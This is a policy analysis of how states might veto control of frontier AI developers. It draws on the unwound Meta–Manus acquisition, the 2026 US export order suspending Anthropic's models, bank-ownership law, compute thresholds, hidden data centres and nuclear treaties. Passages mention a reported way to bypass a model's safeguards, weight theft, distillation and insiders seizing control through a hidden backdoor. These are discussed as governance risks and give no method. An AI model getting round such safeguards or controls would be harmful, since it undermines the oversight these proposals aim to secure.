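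Meta's purchase of Manus is the best recent test of a late veto. Manus sells an AI agent that can code an app or carry out market research with little supervision. When the agent launched in March 2025, it ran partly on Anthropic's models, so Manus was not itself a frontier developer. Its founders started the business in China but moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore.

Meta announced its acquisition of Manus on 29 December 2025, at a reported price of more than $2 billion (Fortune, 2025). Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

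Meta, an American company, was buying Manus, a Singaporean one, so it was unclear whether China could intervene. But the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal* notes that Manus had grown out of companies registered in Beijing. Several Chinese regulators began examining the sale in January. Liu's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* cites a Financial Times report that in March China barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country.

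On 27 April 2026, the NDRC published a one-line statement prohibiting the acquisition and requiring the parties to withdraw from it. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

By then Meta had owned Manus for months. It had put Manus's technology into some of its products and moved the staff into its Singapore offices, and the former shareholders had received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* says China gave the companies several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, with possible penalties if they failed.

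The separation took four months. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its employees from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) explains that the company would delete data that some users had created since the day Meta bought Manus, to satisfy regulators in particular jurisdictions. The deletion ran from 23 to 24 August, and users who had made a backup could restore it the next day. Manus formally resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

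Accounts of the buyback differ slightly. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), citing people close to Manus, reported that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back for $2 billion. A few days later, 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* described the buyback as a plan that also involved Manus's managers. Under that plan, Tencent might become the largest shareholder but would not take control. The article added that China intended to lift the founders' travel ban.

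The forced separation did not ruin Manus. The company soon raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Its valuation may have doubled to $4 billion.

China's order limited who could own Manus, though China did not choose these owners. The order prohibited foreign investment in the acquisition without naming Meta, so China would presumably have objected to another American buyer too. The investors named in the buyback and the new funding round are mostly Chinese firms, and they do not include Benchmark, the American fund that had backed Manus before the sale. A veto that blocked only one buyer would have left Manus a wider choice of owners.

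### What a late veto can recover

Just after the April order, a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning to others, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. This was too pessimistic about whether the deal could be legally undone. The shares changed hands again, the founders resumed control and Meta lost its new subsidiary.

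The technology is harder to take back. The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* describes an internal memo in which Meta told employees to move their existing Manus projects onto its own systems. Meta also had five months to study how the product worked before it began splitting off Manus's operations and data. Even if Meta deleted its files, its engineers would remember what they had learned, and an outsider would struggle to check that every copy of the code was gone.

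This probably mattered less for Manus than it would for a frontier developer. Much of Manus's value was in its product and the team improving it, and Meta lost both. Suppose Meta had instead bought a company with the most capable model in the world and copied its weights. If a veto had then forced the same separation, the original owners would have their company back, but Meta could still run the model, so both would control it.

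China also had advantages that other states would lack. Two of the founders were in the country, and several former investors had businesses there and were willing to cooperate. Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers based in China. If a group of middle powers tried to undo a merger between two American developers, probably none of the founders would be in their territory, few of the investors would have businesses there, and a smaller share of the developers' revenue would come from there.

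The simplest protection is to bar companies from completing a deal before the review ends, as most merger laws do. For frontier AI, the rule would also have to stop the companies from sharing model weights or moving staff in the meantime.

### How Europe approves the owners of banks

EU banking law offers a model of a more limited veto. Anyone who wants to hold at least 10% of a bank, or enough influence to affect its management, must first notify the supervisor. They must notify it again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) decides after a national supervisor has prepared the case.

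The supervisor may refuse only on reasonable grounds under five headings, or because the buyer has supplied incomplete information:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation and experience of the people who would run the bank
- the buyer's finances
- whether the bank could still meet its legal requirements
- any suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing

The law forbids supervisors from considering whether the market needs the deal. They have 60 working days from the complete notification to decide, and can pause that period once, for at most 30 working days, to ask for more information. A refusal must be in writing and give reasons, and if supervisors don't issue one by the deadline, the buyer is automatically approved.

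These limits make it harder for a supervisor to use its veto to choose the buyer. A supervisor that preferred another buyer would still have to find something wrong with the proposed one. Political opposition is not one of the grounds for refusal, and in March 2025 the ECB let the Italian bank UniCredit raise its stake in Commerzbank to 29.9% even though the German government openly opposed a takeover.

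How well such limits work also depends on what other powers a government has. When UniCredit bid for another Italian bank, Banco BPM, Italy attached conditions under a separate national-security law. UniCredit dropped the bid in July 2025, blaming the uncertainty. If a treaty on frontier AI restricted the reasons for a joint refusal but left every member free to use its own investment law, the strongest members could still block candidates for any reason.

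Treating silence as consent needs more care with AI than with banks. A bank supervisor that misses a deadline can still inspect the bank, restrict its business or withdraw its licence. States that missed a deadline on frontier AI might have no second chance. But treating silence as refusal would let any slow or hostile government stop a candidate without giving a reason, much as China did with Qualcomm. A reasonable compromise might be a short extension of the deadline that only a vote of the members could grant.

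### Blocking use without blocking control

The US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 restricted who could use the models, not who could control the developer. The letter, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, banned foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no time to check customers' nationalities, so everyone lost access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

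Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

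The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to named Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreigners. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. CFIUS, by contrast, would have had to consult several departments before stopping a foreign purchase of the company.

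It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously excluded "potential access" from its idea of release and treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by training another system on its answers, known as distillation. But the rules exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

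Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release under American export law, because whoever has the weights has the technology itself. So the law seems to give the government a firmer basis for stopping a transfer of control to foreigners than for stopping them from using a model.

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the option of restoring the controls.

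Anthropic held the weights throughout, its directors and owners stayed the same, and the order did not stop its American staff from training new models. Although the order was about use, it shifted some control to the government that issued it, which gained influence over how Anthropic would manage later systems. Foreign customers lost access and had no say. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

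A country can ban a model from its own market, but the developer can still use the model in its home country, for research or cyberattacks. Blocking control of the model would have to stop that use too. This difference matters most to other states when a developer threatens them without selling them anything.

### Changes of control that no filing reveals

Investment review and merger control usually begin when a buyer files a notice. Nobody would file one in the cases below, so a treaty would need another event to trigger a review.

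| How control changes | First event outsiders might see | Would a veto come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains its own frontier system | Construction of a large data centre, or an unusually large rental of compute | Possibly, if states act before training ends |
| A government nationalises a developer | An emergency order or a new law | Rarely |
| Someone steals the model weights | The developer reports a theft, or a very similar model appears | Almost never |
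| Insiders take over a developer | A sudden change of directors or chief executive | Only if the struggle drags on |
| A new government inherits control | An election result or a coup | After an election, perhaps; after a coup, no |

Training is the most important of these, because it is how every leading developer reached the frontier. Competition law can punish a company for abusing a dominant position, but it does not normally stop one from growing by making a better product. CFIUS also has no role when an American company trains its own model.

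A large data centre is hard to hide and takes time to build, though less than it used to. xAI, now SpaceXAI, said it built its first one in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. If a review on CFIUS's 105-day timetable had begun on the first day of construction, it would have finished 17 days before the data centre was built. Training would have added some time. But states cannot tell from a building what its owner will train there, and a developer can instead rent computing power in several places. States that waited for a model's public release might be months late, since the developer would already have been using it internally.

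Investment reviews generally look for foreign buyers, so they do not stop a home government from taking control of a company, which can happen overnight. On the evening of 8 April 1952, President Truman announced that the US government was seizing most of the country's steel mills, and the order took effect within hours. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, but it was an American court applying American law, and a foreign government could not have brought the case.

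A government might also take control gradually, without a single day that marks the change, through conditions like those Anthropic accepted or a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel. A treaty could set a formal step as the trigger, such as a government gaining the right to appoint directors or to direct training, but governments would then have a reason to seek the same influence through informal requests. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the US government's request.

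Theft leaves the original owner in possession, so outsiders may see no change. According to US prosecutors, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until the end of 2023. A thief could copy a model's weights much faster than any group of states could meet, and by the time the developer noticed, the states might not know whom to refuse. Distillation is slower and takes many queries, which a developer can sometimes detect. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. A thief still needs compute to run a stolen model, so a refusal could have some effect if other states controlled the supply of compute.

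A struggle among insiders could also be over before the states had agreed to meet. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and by the following Tuesday night the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the board. Practical control moved twice in five days without any sale of shares. That dispute was public, but insiders who used a hidden backdoor could take control without any change of personnel.

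Elections give the most notice of a change of control. The next US presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner takes office 74 days later, inheriting the power to issue letters like the one Anthropic received. States with a veto could decide in that time if they prepared beforehand, though CFIUS's full timetable would be too long. Blocking the winner would mean telling a country that its newly elected government could not use powers its predecessor had held. The states that had banned the Bonapartes from ruling France were unwilling to take a similar step in 1848, when Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte was elected president.

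## Who counts as a candidate, and on what grounds one could be refused

To refuse a candidate, states would have to know that it existed, work out who controlled it and agree on a reason. Several laws already identify frontier developers, but their purpose is to make developers manage and disclose safety risks, so they don't cover some of the candidates that states would most need to be able to veto.

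### Thresholds in existing law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and looks more closely at whoever exceeds it. In most AI laws, that quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

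| Law | Training threshold | Further tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test; yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

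The EU rule is the most flexible. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also decide that a smaller model poses such risk because of its capabilities or impact. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the thresholds in the three state laws materially identical.

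The state laws would miss some obvious candidates for a veto. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a "person" and limits that word to individuals and nongovernmental groups, which excludes government-run laboratories. The act's revenue test lets a well-funded start-up with no product avoid the heavier duties. The lighter duties include a public report on each new model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a company that kept its best system for internal use could publish nothing about it.

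Training compute is also the wrong measure for a developer that gets its lead from running models instead of training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it examined attaches duties to training compute and none to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. A developer can stay under a training threshold and still reach frontier capability by letting a smaller model work longer on each problem. It can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. The state laws partly close this gap by counting the compute used for later modifications together with that used for the original training.

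Training is also becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. At the slow rate, a newcomer could match it while staying below the American threshold in about eight months, and below the European one in under three years. At the fast rate, this would take about two months and nine months, respectively.

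Fixed thresholds also catch more models as the leading developers use more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

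Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Barnett wants to catch every dangerous model, even one that is years behind the leaders, and so argues that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient. A veto over who controls frontier AI mainly needs to cover the leaders, so a threshold that rises with the frontier makes more sense.

A treaty could do this with a relative test, such as covering any developer with at least a tenth of the largest developer's compute. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, that threshold would have been about 174,000 H100-equivalents, and all five leading American developers would have easily exceeded it. The test might miss a Chinese developer that builds capable models with less compute, so states would also need a power to designate developers by capability, as the Commission has for models. A relative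 test would also make it hard for developers to know in advance whether they will be covered, because that depends on their rivals' compute. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's yearly review of its definitions must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### Could a project stay secret?

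A candidate that expected a refusal would have a reason to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data centre outsiders are likely to notice has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that its owner isn't trying to conceal it. A facility that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

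The figure is based on a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are less useful by themselves, because smelters, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred ordinary data centres draw as much power.

If the owner tries to hide the facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to conceal. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

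*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even a data centre on the seabed could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under demanding conditions, and that it might escape detection completely once it was running. Satellites would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if somebody was using them to watch cable-laying ships and the yards where such structures are built.

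Investigators can also track people and money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or its chips, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and their suppliers keep records.

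A rough calculation suggests that a secret project with a hidden facility could cross every threshold in the table. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, ten thousand of them would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to perform 10²⁶. A hundred thousand would reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. The project would still have less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had at the end of 2025, so it could hardly overtake them without much better methods or stolen weights.

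A government is the candidate most likely to stay secret. Barnett points out that states may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research, so even a state with no secret programme would find it hard to prove that it has none. A secret programme might not need a hidden building, because the government could rent capacity in a commercial data centre.

### Why open weights leave nobody to refuse

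Refusing a developer that has already published its model's weights would not stop anyone else from running or retraining the model, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running such a model takes only a few chips, though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000.

The people who hold copies would still not be equally powerful. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model with one terabyte of weights, so somebody with sixteen could run one copy, and a company with a million could run about 60,000. If the most capable model in the world were open, whoever had the most compute could get the most out of it, and states that feared domination would have to treat the large owners of compute as the candidates. These states could also refuse to let the developer train a successor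 or publish the weights at all.

### Who could redirect the system

Once states have found a candidate, they need to know who could change what its system does. The answer varies considerably among OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a company under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft then held about 27% of the shares, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. So the Foundation, unlike Microsoft, had the legal power to redirect OpenAI's systems. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. A staff revolt in 2023 also forced the previous board to reinstate Sam Altman, so employees might not carry out whatever the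 directors decide.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls the company. He owns about 13% of the shares but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders could not remove him even if they all voted together. Meta told investors in its 2012 prospectus that when he died his shares would pass to whomever he had designated, so a private document could settle the succession. States that accepted Meta under Zuckerberg might want to make a new decision about his heir.

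Alibaba has public shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of its senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors. The Chinese government has more power over the company than either group. In November 2020, regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave up control of it in 2023. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The American government can intervene in its companies too, as it did with Anthropic, but American companies have a better chance than Chinese ones of overturning an order in court.

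Lists of owners would reveal little of this. New York will require large private developers to name every owner of 5% or more, but publicly traded developers need only name owners of 50% or more. If that means 50% of the shares, Meta would have nobody to name. OpenAI's list would include both Microsoft and the Foundation without showing which of them appoints the board.

The American rules on foreign investment come closer to what a veto would need. They define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not anyone uses that power. For a frontier developer, those matters would include starting a training run, copying the weights, changing the model's instructions and shutting it down. Inspectors could list who has the legal authority to order each of these actions and, separately, whose computer accounts allow them to carry it out. If the two lists differed,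 states would know that the official controller was not the only person with meaningful control, although neither list would include a well-hidden backdoor.

### Five kinds of rule

Veto holders could judge candidates one at a time or agree on a general rule. The table applies five possible rules to the five American and three Chinese developers named earlier.

| Type of rule | Example | Developers left | Could a refused developer qualify later? |
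|---|---|---|---|
| Named exclusion | Meta may not take control | 7 | Only if the states lift the ban |
| Class exclusion | No developer under American or Chinese law | 0 | Only by moving abroad |
| Cut-off date | Only developers that had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by July 2026 | A handful at most | No |
| Conduct test | Only developers that accept inspections | 0 to 8 | Yes, by accepting them |
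| Political system | Only developers based in democracies | 5, all American | Only by moving, or if its country changes |

Excluding a candidate by name is the easiest kind of exclusion to understand but also to evade, because the people and the model weights can move to a company with another name. The class exclusions that once barred whole royal dynasties from thrones avoided this problem, although governments still argued about who belonged to a dynasty.

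A test based on conduct gives candidates the most control over whether they are accepted. Belfield suggests one for states, in which only countries whose AI regulation had been certified by an international agency could import the most advanced chips. Any state could qualify by meeting the standard, and the agency would not need to decide which states it favored.

But conduct is hard to measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review treaty proposals and find that tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. They also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. One researcher assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while others want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. A veto normally puts the burden on the states, because the candidate goes ahead unless they object.

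Evidence about the controller's conduct is also limited because a developer that intends to abuse its power has reason to behave well until it has that power. Audits like those Illinois will require can establish whether a company follows its own rules and who is responsible for them, but they can't reveal what its leaders would do with a decisive lead. States that feared domination would still have to rely partly on judgement, and a conduct test restricts their use of it.

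Whether a rule amounts to appointment depends on how many candidates it leaves and whether others can join them. If states approve one developer and close the list, they have appointed that developer. If they approve several and close the list, they have appointed a group, although its members still compete with one another. If any developer that accepts inspections can join the list, the states have appointed nobody, even if only one has qualified so far. But other developers must realistically be able to meet the conditions. Only a few could meet a rule that required a million chips as well as inspections.

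### The nuclear cut-off date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, contains the best-known cut-off date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

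Because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date had already passed, no country could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. An AI treaty with a future cutoff date would encourage that kind of rush. The nuclear criterion was also fairly objective. Other countries can usually detect a nuclear explosion, whereas an AI training run leaves no comparable signal. Israel had probably assembled a device by mid-1967 but had not openly tested one, so the treaty's definition excluded it without anyone having to prove what it possessed.

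The rule effectively limited nuclear-power status to five countries, and some of those it excluded refused to accept this. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined the treaty, which it calls discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel have not joined either. An AI treaty with the cut-off in the table would probably favour American developers, since most Chinese ones have much less compute. China would then have at least as much reason to stay out as India had.

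The date also did not settle what happened when a nuclear power ceased to exist. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In 1992 these four states and the United States agreed that Russia would inherit the Soviet position as a nuclear power and the other three would join the treaty as non-nuclear states. Ukraine had well over a thousand strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow held the launch codes. If a frontier developer broke up, states would likewise have to choose between the part with the data centres and the part with practical control.

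### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a prominent case for judging AI powers by their political system. In an October 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use its military advantage and an offer to share AI's benefits to persuade other countries to support it. Amodei fears that AI could make dictatorship much harder to overthrow, because a ruler with automated surveillance and forces would need the cooperation of fewer people.

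Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes the essay as calling for governments to be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, and for a coalition of democracies to coordinate their rules. Coalition members would share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. He treats worldwide participation as a longer-term aspiration.

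Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, objects that a failure of control could harm members of the coalition and non-members alike, and that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including countries the coalition does not trust. He also thinks states are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. He says Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits. Ryan would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with broader legitimacy, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

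Ryan is right that a coalition would have trouble inspecting countries it had excluded, but his own model is less fair than he suggests. He praises the Non-Proliferation Treaty as designed for rivals as well as friends, yet it brought the rivals in by recognising five existing nuclear powers and asking all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. He also concedes that verification can fail for political reasons, as it did in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons.

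The main problem with using Amodei's test for a veto over control is that it addresses only one of the fears that might lead states to want a veto. It would keep frontier AI away from Chinese developers and leave it with five American ones, including his own. A Brazilian or Indian government worried about American dominance would gain nothing from it. In another essay, published in January 2026, Amodei included democracies with strong AI industries, and AI companies themselves, among those that might use AI to seize excessive power. But a test based on a country's political system cannot distinguish a restrained democratic government from a reckless one. Someone would also have to decide which countries are democracies, and decide again after a disputed election.

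### The shortage of neutral candidates

All eight developers answer to the United States or China, which creates the same difficulty for each of these rules. Either country would probably demand a veto as a condition of joining a treaty, and it would then be judging its own companies and their main rivals.

A treaty could bar states from voting on their own developers. Under a similar rule in the UN Charter, a Security Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, although members have often ignored the rule. Abstention would stop the United States from protecting OpenAI, but the United States and China could still refuse each other's developers. The rule would work better if only other states held the veto, but neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to agree to that.

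States could also look for a candidate from a middle power, such as Mistral in France. The Dutch company ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. But Mistral depends on Nvidia chips, whose export the American government can restrict, and France has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council. A French developer would be more neutral between Washington and Beijing than OpenAI, but other governments might not consider it neutral.

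Swiss public institutions have produced something closer to a neutral system. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold. They published the weights, so Switzerland doesn't control who uses the model.

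A small country that reached the frontier might not stay neutral for long. The great powers accepted minor princes as kings of Greece and Belgium partly because the throne did not make them a threat. Control of the world's most capable AI could make Switzerland a threat, and its neighbours might then want a veto over it. Ownership by many states would reduce this danger if no single member could direct the system, but the shared developer would still need chips and a site, and some government would have authority over each.

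States could also get around the shortage of neutral candidates by limiting how much any one candidate can control. A treaty could, for example, let states refuse anyone who would hold more than a third of the world's AI compute. Google, the largest single owner, has about a quarter, so every company would pass today. If the limit applied to all the compute in one country, the United States, with roughly 70%, would fail. Which version states choose would depend on whether they fear companies or governments more.

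Neutral candidates might become more common without any treaty. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which extra compute brings diminishing returns, so the advantage of the largest systems over cheaper ones shrinks. Developers in many countries could come close to the frontier, as Moonshot and Alibaba already have with the limited compute available in China. States would have more acceptable candidates to choose from but less reason to fear any one of them, so a veto would matter less.

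## Proposals for joint oversight, and what each lets states block

Most proposals for joint oversight of frontier AI would either stop systems regardless of who controls them, or put a new joint body in control and shut out everyone else. Some of their rules come close to letting states veto who controls a system. The oldest proposal for joint oversight dealt with atomic energy, and it failed partly because the great powers could not agree on who could veto what.

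### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. It would spread these plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

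The committee preferred ownership to inspection because, if each country ran its own reactors, inspectors would have to judge whether a legal plant had a secret purpose. If only the authority could run them, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* similarly argues that an international monopoly on advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring than limits on each country's development, though it might erode national sovereignty. The paper also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

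A monopoly would simplify inspection less for AI than for uranium, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. An inspector who found a large data centre outside the monopoly would still have to determine what it was computing.

The Soviet Union objected most strongly to losing its veto. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the great powers had founded the UN on unanimity among themselves and that Baruch's rule would undermine the Charter. With the five vetoes, only 57 possible coalitions in the original eleven-member Security Council could approve a punishment. Without them, any seven or more members could approve one, which raises the number of coalitions to 562. The Soviet Union would then have needed four other members to block a punishment, and in 1946 it could rely only on Poland.

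The United States would also have given up its veto over punishments, but most of the other members were American allies or depended on American aid. Gromyko expected a similar majority to run the atomic authority, and he told the Council in 1947 that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill.

He also disliked the order of events. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme. Gromyko's counter-proposal reversed that order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own law. The Americans would then have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

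Acheson thought Baruch's addition was a mistake because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would mean war, whatever the voting rule. In December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb the following year.

A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Both governments could accept failure, because without a deal the Americans kept their bombs and Soviet scientists kept working on theirs. A treaty on frontier AI would face the same difficulty if the leading developer's government were content without one and its main rival expected to catch up.

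The Baruch Plan also went far beyond a right to block, since it would have excluded every government from the dangerous parts of atomic energy and put a new international authority in control of them.

### A ban run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty whose voting rule is almost the opposite of Baruch's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the two strongest countries, the United States and China, a veto over nearly everything. Scher and his co-authors assume that neither country would join without the kind of protection that Baruch's rule was meant to deny great powers.

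They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce it, they limit training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without a report | Nobody |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with written approval and monitoring | An American inspector, a Chinese inspector or the technical body |
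| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions | Already banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions | Already banned |

The limits are low. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the lower one, 10²² operations, in about a week, and GPT-4's training used roughly twenty times the upper one. Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

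Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint a director-general for a four-year term. The director-general would lead a technical body that tracked chips, reviewed training runs and kept a list of permitted training methods. The Council would need both members' agreement to do anything new, and either could veto any decision of the technical body.

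By Coleman's measures, each of the two members would have a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of one third. If the Council expanded to five members under the same rule, the power to initiate would fall to about 0.03. Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of members small because an agreement that needs fewer signatures to amend can respond faster to new technology.

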